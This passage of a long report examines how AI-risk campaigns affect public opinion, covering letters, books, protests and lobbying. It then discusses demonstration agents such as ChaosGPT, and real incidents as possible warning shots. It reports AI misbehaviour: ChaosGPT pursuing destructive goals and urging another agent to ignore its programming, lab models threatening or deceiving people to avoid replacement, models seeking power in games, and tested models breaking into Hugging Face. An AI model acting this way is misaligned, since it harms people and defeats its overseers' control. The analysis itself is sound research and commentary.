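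Reagan may have been the most important viewer. He watched the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in an article also called *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to reverse his Soviet policy. Overpeck finds no immediate effect. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and sped up research on a missile shield, and the two countries didn't resume arms talks for more than a year. He also had other reasons to be frightened, because earlier that November the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. If Craig is right, the film's greatest effect came from a private screening rather than the broadcast to 100 million viewers.

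### Carbon offsets near the cinema

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary in which the former vice president Al Gore lectures on climate change, was made to raise awareness. *“An Inconvenient Truth” Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) studied a group of cinemagoers and a group of students. After watching the film, people knew more about the causes of global warming, worried more about the environment and were more willing to cut their own emissions. A month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

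People who choose to see a film about climate change probably care about the climate already, so it is difficult to tell how the film affected them. To address this problem, Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied *An Inconvenient Truth* using records from Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sells carbon offsets. An offset pays for a project, such as planting trees, to make up for the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen had the date and postal district of 12,902 purchases, and a list of the 1,389 districts where a cinema had shown the film. He compared purchases in districts within ten miles of such a cinema with purchases in districts further away.

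Because people near the cinemas always bought more offsets, he compared how much sales had changed in each group. Suppose monthly sales rise from 100 to 180 near the cinemas and from 20 to 24 elsewhere. Sales near the cinemas are 1.8 times their old level, but without the film they would probably have risen to 1.2 times that level, as they did elsewhere. The film's effect is therefore 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, an increase of 50%.

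Those sales figures are invented, but 50% is Jacobsen's estimate for the film's first two months. By the third month, the difference between the two groups was back to normal. The offsets usually covered a year, so people the film had permanently persuaded should have bought another the following summer, but Jacobsen found little evidence that they did.

The increase was small in absolute terms. Jacobsen's averages imply that districts near a cinema bought about 450 offsets in a typical month, so a 50% increase for two months would be about 450 extra purchases, worth $47,000. The actual number was probably lower, because sales in 2006 were lower than they later became. The film took about $20 million at American cinemas in the same two months. However, Carbonfund was only one seller, and viewers could have helped in many other ways.

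Jacobsen also explains why he didn't measure a more important outcome, such as electricity use. If 2% of a district's residents saw the film and each of them used 10% less electricity, the district's consumption would fall by 0.2%, which is too little to detect. National polls have the same problem. If a video about AI risk reached 2% of adults and changed the minds of a tenth of them, a poll would move by 0.2 points, but a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. So a poll that shows no change after a campaign rules out a large effect but not a small one.

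An article on Skeptical Science describes research by Robert Brulle that attributes most of the partisan division over climate change to the opposing positions of Democratic and Republican leaders. Gore's critics often blame him for this division, and Brulle thinks his findings should settle the matter. The research makes Gore a less likely main cause, though he was a prominent Democrat himself. It also suggests that advocates for AI safety should worry more about what party leaders say than about who presents their film.

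### Seat belts and cigarettes

Health campaigns provide far more evidence than any single film. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns*, by Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues, combines the results of 48 American mass-media campaigns, with 168,362 respondents in all. It measures each effect as a correlation between exposure to the campaign and adopting the behavior it promoted.

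| Behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt | 0.15 |
| Looking after one's teeth | 0.13 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 0.09 |
| Preventing heart disease | 0.05 |
| Not smoking | 0.05 |
| Screening for breast and cervical cancer | 0.04 |
| Safer sex | 0.04 |

If half the population sees a campaign and half wears seat belts, a correlation of 0.15 means that 57.5% of those who saw the campaign wear them, compared with 42.5% of those who didn't. For smoking, the same calculation gives 52.5% and 47.5%. Snyder and colleagues call these effects small and advise campaigners to set modest goals, but a difference of five percentage points across a country can be a lot of people.

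Campaigns worked better when they included enforcement, such as police stops in seat-belt campaigns. They were also better at getting people to start something new than to give something up. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, which examines 22 earlier reviews, finds that campaigns to make people exercise raised awareness but led to only modest changes in attitudes and intentions.

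Effects also tend to end with the campaign. In Minnesota, young people became less open to smoking while a prevention campaign was on the air, but this improvement had begun to reverse within six months of the campaign's end. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* among the films that mobilised the public. The research supports their claim for salience and short bursts of action, but neither film was backed by enforcement, such as police roadblocks, to keep people doing what it had persuaded them to do.

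This suggests that a campaign usually has a lasting effect only if it continues, or if a law or habit takes over when it stops. A habit is hard to form around AI risk because worried people have no simple precaution to repeat, like fastening a seat belt. The most useful thing they can do is press someone else to act, and they may do that only once.

### Two open letters in 2023

The table lists the best-known campaigns about AI risk. Campaigners collected most of the output figures themselves, and the only figures on lawmakers in ControlAI's campaign come from ControlAI.

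| Campaign | What it asked for | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 signatures |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | A worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence | A bestselling book |
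| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 100,000 signatures |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Tools that could slow AI development later | About 1,200 signatures |
| ControlAI's briefings in Britain | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Over 150 lawmakers briefed |

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter made a specific demand, so its failure was easy to see. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that year. But few people could have expected competing companies to stop because of a letter, and a campaign can ask for more than it expects to get in order to start a debate.

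The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it because it did not commit them to any specific action. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention. Even so, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and the researchers see no strong evidence that such warnings made people more interested in regulation.

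Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was still about half two years later. The question covers every kind of worry about AI. Millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time in those months, so the letters may not have caused the rise. If they did, they were among the most successful campaigns described here.

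Nobody can repeat Jacobsen's comparison for the letters, because they reached the whole country at once. The next best evidence would be a daily survey with the same question, starting in mid-May 2023. A jump on 30 May, when the statement came out, would be good evidence that it had an effect, while a steady rise would suggest that ChatGPT and everyday news mattered more.

The statement is more likely to have influenced officials. The president of the European Commission quoted it in a speech that September. Britain announced its AI summit within weeks of the statement, although Leicht credits private meetings with safety advocates for the summit. The two explanations could both be true, since an adviser can more easily persuade a minister to hold a summit on extinction after the leading companies have said publicly that extinction is possible.

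### A book and a ban

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that states MIRI's message bluntly. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, a good result for an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Trippenbach and colleagues predict that such a title will catch people's attention and then make them defensive, so most will dismiss it. They didn't test this on the book's readers. Those readers are also unusual, like Gore's cinemagoers, because people who buy a book with that title are probably already curious or worried.

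A book can also have an effect by reaching a few readers in important positions. Transformer reports that the authors met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Soares has since toured with the book and spoken at a protest. A meeting with a senator achieves very little unless it leads to a bill, in which case it matters more than a thousand sales.

Influential readers may also draw the wrong conclusion. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the same danger, helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. An evaluation of the book's sales and reviews after one year would have missed what may have been its largest effect. A book was less likely to have this effect in 2025, because several rich companies were already openly trying to build superintelligence.

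The Future of Life Institute's second statement followed a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. This was a much larger demand than a six-month pause, yet the statement collected more than three times as many signatures, from people as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

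The two totals aren't comparable, so they don't show that support grew. The institute had two more years of experience and a larger following in 2025, and people can sign in a minute after seeing a celebrity's post. The range of signatories is stronger evidence. Bannon's name could reassure a conservative who distrusts scientists, and it makes signing on somewhat less risky for a Republican politician. A poll that the institute published with the statement found that most Americans opposed building superintelligence before anyone has shown that it is safe. The poll measured opinions people already held, so it can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind.

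### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had far fewer signatures than either of the institute's letters, but all of them came from employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI. It warned that these companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down unless the others do. The employees therefore asked the US government to work with other countries on tools and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

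*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures. A day later it had 1,224. The organisers had evidently collected most of the signatures before the letter became public, so the total is a better measure of their work inside the companies than of the public response. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two nonprofits that helped, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.

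The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They didn't all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take, and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

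Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's wording made such broad support possible. The letter asks for preparation rather than a slowdown now, refers to "pacing" AI rather than pausing it, and doesn't explicitly say that the danger includes extinction. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about extinction, but he thinks the letter is about as strong as it could be without losing signatories.

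The employees made much the same choice as the advocates who would rather begin with jobs than with extinction, though for a different audience. Their choice has the same drawback, because a reader who knows nothing about AI risk could finish the letter thinking that society needs more time to adjust to a useful technology.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm also works by creating common knowledge. An engineer who privately worried about the pace of progress could now see more than a thousand colleagues' names, and knew that they could see hers. The letter created this shared awareness among people inside the industry, whom Yudkowsky accused of staying calm because everyone else looked calm. It probably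 did much less for the public, since few of them will have looked at the list.

Companies responded within hours. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed that AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. The same day, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time.

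These responses were much warmer than any the pause letter received, but they are weak evidence that this letter changed anyone's position. Anthropic was welcoming a statement that its own chief executive had signed. Altman was talking about the break-in by OpenAI's models, which the company had disclosed the week before, and he might well have said the same without the letter. A company that agrees AI may need pacing is also not obliged to slow down. The letter's request was to the government, so its success depends on whether officials pay for the tools and negotiate with other countries over how to use them.

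### Protesters, videos and members of parliament

Protests about AI risk have been small. The rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, in a city with a long history of protest. According to Transformer, AI-generated coverage illustrated the rally with a picture of a dense crowd and a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. The picture may have made the rally seem larger than it was, and it showed a protest about jobs rather than AI risk.

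A small protest can help if its complaint is precise. In June 2025 the campaign group PauseAI gathered a few dozen people outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing enough information about its safety tests. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. The complaint was about one company and a promise anyone could look up, so a politician could sign the letter without believing that AI might kill everyone.

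The American group Stop AI prefers civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender who represented some of them walked on stage during a talk by Altman and handed him a summons to their trial. Video of this spread widely and got the protesters into the news, but viewers would have learned that Altman had a legal problem and perhaps nothing about why the group was protesting.

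Online video reaches far more people than protests do. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains creators to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and ControlAI has paid for videos by established YouTubers. View counts can exaggerate a campaign's reach, because a platform may count someone who leaves after half a minute. ControlAI's videos direct viewers to a web page that helps them write to their representatives. This is better than relying on views alone, because the campaign can count how many viewers acted.

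An advertiser can estimate how many cars pass a billboard, but not how many drivers read the message or believe it. Billboards are useful for research because they stay in one place. A campaign could choose 20 similar towns, put billboards in ten chosen at random, and survey all 20 before and after. This would be better than Jacobsen's study, because cinemas chose where to show Gore's film. It would also need either a very strong effect or many thousands of interviews, for the reason Jacobsen gives about electricity.

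ControlAI's work with British lawmakers has produced the clearest result of any of these campaigns. Of the more than 150 lawmakers it briefed, 112 later supported its statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Their public support is a stronger commitment than a voter's answer to a poll, because opponents and journalists can hold them to it later.

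The figure also has limits. It comes from the campaign itself, lawmakers who disliked the idea probably declined the meeting, and supporting a statement is much easier than voting against one's party. Some of the 112 may have agreed before they were briefed. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by offering them in random order and, before reaching the second half of the list, asking every lawmaker for support at the same time. If many more of the briefed lawmakers said yes, the briefings would explain the difference.

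Still, this approach avoids several of the problems that weakened the films. The people ControlAI persuades have the power to act, and the group can go back to them when a bill comes up. The approach doesn't depend on voters making AI a priority, though a government can more easily ignore the 112 if voters aren't asking for action either.

### Disruption and violence

Cathy Rogers gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks made people dislike the protesters but may have helped more moderate groups. She and three colleagues later tested the idea when another climate group, Just Stop Oil, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. They surveyed the same people before and after the protests, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and there was no comparison group that hadn't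 heard of the protests, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if disruption discredited the whole cause.

Violence seems to have a different effect. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American civil-rights protests in the 1960s and found that white voters near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, particularly when police or bystanders attacked the protesters. Where protesters used violence, white voters moved towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. Those protests involved many people and a well-known cause, so an attack by one person for a little-known cause might have a weaker effect, or a worse one if the attack is the first thing people hear about the cause.

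Organisations that warn of extinction have already had to deal with threats and violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a report that a man once associated with Stop AI had threatened them. Stop AI said he was no longer a member. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI and most people in AI safety condemned all violence. Howe's count of articles and videos suggests that the attack spread the idea that fear of extinction is dangerous more than it spread the fear itself.

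Members of the public were less disapproving, at least online. Transformer found people on Instagram and Reddit cheering the attacker on, many under their full names, and compared this with admiration for the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024. The people joking about the firebomb aren't a representative sample of the public, and most seemed angry at billionaires rather than afraid of superintelligence. But their comments make it harder to assume that the attack turned the public against AI's critics. Comparing answers to the same poll questions from March and May 2026 could show whether it did, if separate questions covered AI companies, AI risk and the people who warn of it.

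Critics also ask whether the warnings themselves encourage violence. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have talked about the end of civilisation for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This comparison is reasonable and counts against the idea that any warning of catastrophe will produce attackers, but it is less reassuring about the most extreme warnings. Climate campaigners usually describe damage that has many causes and builds up over decades, whereas some people who warn about AI say that a handful of companies may soon kill everyone, and name the people who run them.

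## Could a deliberately simple autonomous system publicise the problem?

Most campaigns about AI risk rely on a letter, a book or a famous speaker to interest reporters. An advocate could instead build an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one), make it too weak to do any harm, and let it pursue an alarming goal in public. Reporters could then write about what a particular agent did on a particular day.

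A deliberately simple autonomous system would be built to show people a danger rather than to do useful work. Its weakness would be part of the message, because someone who watched a weak system try to gain power might wonder what a stronger one would do.

### From accidents to pranks

The idea that a small AI disaster might prevent a large one predates today's chatbots. When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, someone playing devil's advocate online suggested that its warnings could backfire, because rules that prevented early accidents might make people complacent, whereas an AI equivalent of Chernobyl would frighten governments into regulating the technology properly. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* raises much the same question. Its candidates for the least bad disaster include a strawberry-picking robot that rips off people's noses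 and a trading system that crashes the world's financial system, though neither writer proposed causing an accident.

Others have looked for ways to frighten people without hurting anyone. In one entry for a fiction contest, researchers decode how a powerful AI system stores its knowledge, then ask it what it expects to happen if they give it free access to the internet. If it expects humans to disappear, they take the answer to world leaders. This requires a very capable system kept securely contained, almost the opposite of a weak one released in public. The entry acknowledges that the plan could fail because the system might hide its real expectations.

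Another version is closer to a deliberately simple system. The demonstration should personally alarm the leaders of several countries but stay legal, like a very good prank. The system should rely on one powerful, narrow skill and have just enough independence to show that it can direct itself.

A demonstration can also be simple in that anyone can understand it at once. *Let's build a fire alarm for AGI* claims that almost nobody was explaining the danger in extremely simple terms, because the people discussing it wrote complicated things for a living. It warns that someone else will eventually fill the gap. It proposes the single number modelled on the Doomsday Clock, but an agent could serve the same purpose if people could describe it in one sentence. In April 2023 somebody made an agent that easily met this condition.

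### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT was a free program that let a language model work without a person typing each instruction. It split the user's goal into steps, wrote out a reason for each and carried them out. One of its first users created ChaosGPT. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that this anonymous user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* lists its five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user let the agent run indefinitely, despite Auto-GPT's advice against doing so.

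In a video of about 25 minutes, ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. Futurism reported that it then asked a second AI agent for help, but that agent replied that it stood for peace, and still refused when ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. ChaosGPT produced a plan to gain power by manipulating people within the law, then announced on Twitter that humans were among the most selfish creatures and that it was committed to eliminating them. It also offered rewards to anyone who accepted its superiority.

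Koebler (2023) wrote in *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* on 7 April, a day after the video appeared, that the agent's total effect on the world was two tweets. The Twitter account later gained more than 7,000 followers, and the video had over 105,000 views when Inquirer Technology covered it in *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'*.

Reporters mostly found the experiment funny. The Decoder called it macabre or entertaining, depending on the reader's point of view, IFLScience called the agent's efforts "pretty laughable", and Futurism wished it better luck next time. But Futurism also worried about the person who had set the goals, more than about anything the agent had managed, and IFLScience worried about what more powerful successors might do.

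The ChaosGPT video's audience was modest. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, has had 5.8 million YouTube views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 55 times as many as the ChaosGPT video had in that early count.

There is no evidence that ChaosGPT changed public opinion, and a poll could hardly have detected any effect it had. If each of the 105,000 views had come from a different American adult, and all of them had become worried about AI, the share of American adults who were worried would have risen by about 0.04 percentage points. More people probably read about ChaosGPT than watched it. But worry about AI was rising that year anyway, and the pause letter, the extinction statement and ChatGPT are all more likely causes of that rise.

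The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* took ChaosGPT more seriously than most reporters did. It said the agent had neither the intelligence nor the means to use a weapon, but illustrated the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each do something dangerous alone, the most reckless of them decides whether it happens. Suppose one user in a million would ask a capable agent to cause a catastrophe. With 10 million users, the chance that nobody asks is about 0.005% (0.999999^10,000,000).

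Some people find AI risk implausible because they can't believe anyone would be foolish enough to start a dangerous system. The best argument for ChaosGPT as a demonstration is that it shows someone tried to do so almost as soon as Auto-GPT came out.

ChaosGPT was much worse at showing how people could lose control of AI. The danger in the nuclear power plant example didn't depend on malice. ChaosGPT's malice came from its instructions, which even included a line about the pleasure it took in destruction, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that AI is dangerous only when somebody tells it to be.

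### Agents with ordinary goals

The nonprofit Sage avoids this problem in AI Village, a public exhibition that opened in 2025. AI models from several companies each have their own computer, share a group chat, and work on goals such as raising money for charity while anyone can watch online. Because the goals are harmless, a misleading message or an ignored instruction looks less scripted.

Viewers of such an exhibition will also see plenty of dull or comic mistakes, which may reassure them. The exhibition may be most useful over several years, as viewers can compare newer models with older ones on the same kinds of task. But people in Moore and colleagues' study soon stopped remarking on unusual weather, and regular viewers might similarly get used to seeing agents improve.

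The audience also needs to know how much of the behaviour came from the people who set up the system. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Google filled a virtual town with agents, each with an identity, a job and relationships. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a party. It threw one for Valentine's Day, and the other agents spread the news and asked each other on dates. The Center for AI Safety includes this among the project's surprising results, but the surprising part was how the other agents responded.

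Laboratory demonstrations give researchers more control. In one well-known type of demonstration, a model doing office work at an invented company finds out that someone plans to replace it, and sometimes threatens or deceives people to prevent this. Headlines about the results can make it sound as if a real employee was threatened or deceived. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also describes research in which language models playing text-based games often deceived others and sought power, without anyone telling them to.

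These results fit the argument for AI risk much better than ChaosGPT did, because the harmful behaviour appears while the system pursues an ordinary goal. Sceptics can still object that the researchers designed a situation in which misbehaving was the obvious move. Researchers can partly answer this objection by reporting how often the behaviour occurred and whether it persisted when they changed the situation, but headlines seldom have room for these details.

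Jeffrey Ladish founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit whose experiments have produced some of these headlines. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he now thinks there is plenty of research and too few people explaining it to the public. He has since appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*. *Let's build a fire alarm for AGI* made a related complaint about the tests for dangerous abilities developed by a group called ARC Evals. It described the tests as valuable but argued that they couldn't work as an alarm, because they were meant for AI companies and most people would never hear about them. If Ladish is right, another demonstration would add little unless its makers also planned how to explain it.

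### A toy or a threat?

A system weak enough to be safe may look like a toy, as ChaosGPT did. A better model and more tools would have made ChaosGPT more impressive, but a system strong enough to alarm people may be dangerous, illegal or both.

Guns don't present this difficulty. Someone who has never seen one might dismiss the idea that a small piece of metal could kill from across a field, and diagrams might not persuade him. Shooting an apple off a fence would convince him, because he could easily imagine a person as the target. The gun is still deadly during the demonstration, but the person holding it decides where it points.

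An AI agent differs in both respects. It is hard to imagine how two rude tweets could lead to a catastrophe. A very capable agent might also choose its own targets, which is what advocates warn about. If they are right that nobody can reliably contain such an agent, they can't promise that their own demonstration would be safe. OpenAI was testing its models in a closed environment when the models broke into Hugging Face, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test.

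A supervised, disclosed demonstration avoids some of these dangers. Its makers would run an agent of modest ability on computers they own, tell everyone involved, and let an independent group monitor it and stop it if necessary. Consent also removes much of the legal problem. Companies pay hackers to test their networks by breaking into them, but in most countries it is a crime to break into a stranger's network to make a point.

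It is harder to avoid looking like a toy, partly because sceptics doubt different things.

| What the sceptic believes | What a demonstration could show | What the sceptic could still say |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do much | An agent finishing a difficult task | It is still nowhere near AGI |
| AI does harm only when told to | An agent deceiving people in pursuit of an ordinary goal | The researchers set a trap, or a smarter system would know better |
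| Nobody would start a dangerous system | Somebody trying to, as with ChaosGPT | Someone would have stopped a system that was really dangerous |
| People could always regain control | A staged escape | It escaped only because its makers let it |

Only a real loss of control could fully answer the last belief, and no responsible demonstration can include one.

Experts are especially hard to surprise. An expert who understands why a program misbehaved can say its instructions made that predictable, and see no reason to change her mind. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who thinks a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same misbehaviour can look like a warning to one person and an "easily patched minor bug" to another.

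Asking for predictions before the demonstration would help. A minister who has said in advance what result would worry her will find it harder to explain that result away, which is why Yudkowsky tried to get his panel of researchers to commit to specific predictions. The advocates would also be taking a risk, because they would have to accept a disappointing result.

A safe demonstration can convince people that AI has one narrow ability. For example, an AI system could imitate a minister's voice, with her permission, so well that she couldn't tell the imitation from her real voice. She would probably never again doubt that AI could impersonate her. But she might then propose only a law against fraud, just as the officials who heard about Mythos focused only on cybersecurity.

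*Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same limit in real disasters. It argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes, so any AI disaster that people survive would almost have to come from "a much dumber AI". People might then respond to that disaster without doing anything about superintelligence. Supervision and disclosure can't remove this limit, because a system that is safe to exhibit has to be even weaker.

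### A drone that never attacked its operator

In 2023 several news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its operator because he stood in the way of its objective. It then emerged that this had happened only in a simulation, and later that there had been no simulation. The columnist Parmy Olson explains in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* that an Air Force colonel speaking at a conference had mistakenly described a thought experiment as real.

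The thought experiment was a fair illustration of AI risk. Like the system designing the nuclear power plant, the drone had a goal that its operator could interfere with, and it had no malice. People who worry about AI had been using similar examples for years, usually without making headlines, but this one became news because people believed it had happened.

Sceptics could then cite the correction, as Olson does at the start of a column arguing that warnings of extinction are partly a marketing tool for AI companies. She also expects people to remember the false version and become more afraid because of it. The episode may therefore have left some people more frightened and others more suspicious.

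An advocate who staged an incident and let reporters believe it was real would do far more damage than the colonel's mistake, because people would have good reason to doubt her later warnings, including the true ones. A hoax also makes fools of the people who believed it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that persuasion depends largely on the audience liking and trusting the speaker, and warns advocates against implying that their listeners are idiots.

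Honest makers also have to plan for people sharing clips of the demonstration without the caption. This can happen within hours, so the explanation needs to be in the demonstration itself, for example in every message the agent posts.

### Does a survived failure work like a vaccine?

A demonstration might also make later warnings less effective. In *Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2024), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, argues that a failure could work like an inoculation. If a weak AI system fails and everyone survives, people may become more resistant to warnings about stronger ones. He is arguing against causing failures on purpose, but the same reasoning applies to a harmless agent that fails in public.

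Years earlier, in The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy mentioned chatbots that turned racist and market crashes caused by trading software, and called the failures of such narrow systems "just a warning". The two views are compatible, since a failure can warn someone who knows what to look for and reassure everyone else.

According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. The theory holds that hearing weakened arguments against a belief prepares a person to resist stronger ones, as a weakened virus prepares the body to fight a disease. McGuire's experiments used beliefs that people had rarely heard challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal.

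*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) divides an inoculation message into a threat, which warns people that someone is going to try to change their minds, and arguments or tools for resisting the attempt. In 2010 Banas and Rains combined the results of earlier studies and found that inoculation worked in many settings, and that it even protected people against arguments the message hadn't mentioned.

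Press coverage of ChaosGPT had roughly this structure. Readers saw a weak version of the claim that AI might destroy humanity, along with a reason to dismiss it, which was that the agent had only produced a few tweets. If resistance spreads to arguments people haven't heard, a reader who laughed at ChaosGPT might also dismiss a careful argument about AI systems that do ordinary work.

The analogy fits a real accident less well, because an accident is refuted only if someone supplies a refutation, such as a company that says it has fixed the fault. If investigators say instead that the fault will recur in stronger systems, people may take the next warning more seriously. Opposition to nuclear power in the United States grew after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, even though nobody died at the time. Yudkowsky draws a gloomier lesson from COVID-19, which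 he says left about half of Americans unwilling to take vaccines. That is an exaggeration, but surviving a disaster clearly doesn't always make people more careful about the next one.

McGuire's participants were also defending beliefs they already held. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* points out that many people's beliefs about AI risk aren't very strong. For these people, an early demonstration may form an opinion rather than protect an existing one.

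People can also become less worried for good reasons, in which case they have learned something and the analogy doesn't apply. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much ChaosGPT's failure should have reassured anyone. Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI will be dangerous at 20%. An agent as weak as ChaosGPT would almost certainly fail either way, so let the chance of failure be 99% if advanced AI will be dangerous and 100% if it won't. After the failure, her estimate should be

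0.20 × 0.99 / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 1.00) ≈ 19.8%.

A fall of 0.2 points is negligible. If her estimate drops to 10%, the failure has affected her in the way Yampolskiy fears. Success at a trivial task shouldn't raise her estimate much either, which limits how much a weak demonstration can honestly help advocates.

Researchers could test Yampolskiy's argument by showing a failed demonstration to a random half of the participants, then giving everyone the same warning about AI. If those who saw the failure found the warning less convincing, the argument would hold for demonstrations. Testing it on real accidents would be much harder.

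### Causing an accident on purpose

An engineered accident differs in kind from an honest demonstration, in which the audience knows what it is watching, the participants have agreed to take part, and the makers try to prevent harm. Someone who engineers an accident has to deceive the public about its cause, and the people it hurts did not consent.

The argument for deliberately causing an accident depends on how much it would reduce the chance of human extinction, which nobody can estimate. If an accident killed 100 people and reduced that chance by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, since about 8 billion people are alive. But nobody can be confident that it would reduce the chance at all. People might conclude that AI disasters are survivable, or governments might start a race, as they did after Sputnik. If the accident were equally likely to raise or lower the chance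 of extinction by one in a million, it would kill 100 people for no expected benefit.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to advocates. If twenty groups each estimated the benefit of causing an accident, the group that overestimated it most would be the most likely to go ahead. The same is true of risky demonstrations, so their makers have good reason to let outsiders decide whether they are safe.

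Accidents that nobody causes but somebody could prevent are harder to judge. Some philosophers have argued that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are dangerous because they let AI systems become more powerful before they fail. Someone who accepts this argument might leave a fault unfixed and hope it leads to a useful scare. That has much the same problem as causing an accident, since it accepts harm to particular people in exchange for an unpredictable effect.

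A researcher who thinks a line of work would only hide deeper problems can reasonably spend her career on something else and tell others why. But if she already knows how to fix a fault that could kill people, she should fix it.

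## Do real AI incidents hold public attention?

A real incident should be harder to dismiss than a demonstration because nobody staged it. People who worry about AI risk call an incident a "warning shot" if it stops short of catastrophe but could alert the public to a larger danger. The best test of this idea so far came in the summer of 2026, when AI systems that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

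### Why people expected a warning shot to work

Governments mostly make rules after something has gone wrong. An advocate who asks a minister to prevent a repeat is making a far more ordinary request than one who asks him to restrict a profitable industry because of something that may never happen. Some people in the industry reasoned the same way. Dario Amodei had said that much tougher action might eventually be right, but only with stronger evidence of an imminent, concrete danger.

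Another argument is that clumsy AI systems will fail before capable ones succeed. One writer illustrates it with 1,000 imaginary systems, all secretly planning to take over the world. Each needs ten years to prepare but has to guess that figure, and the guesses have a standard deviation of two years. The system with the lowest guess, usually under four years, attacks first, far too early, and gives the others away. With only three systems, the lowest guess would average about 8.3 years, and an early failure would be much less certain.

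Even if such failures are likely, people have to recognise them as warnings.

### Why others doubted it

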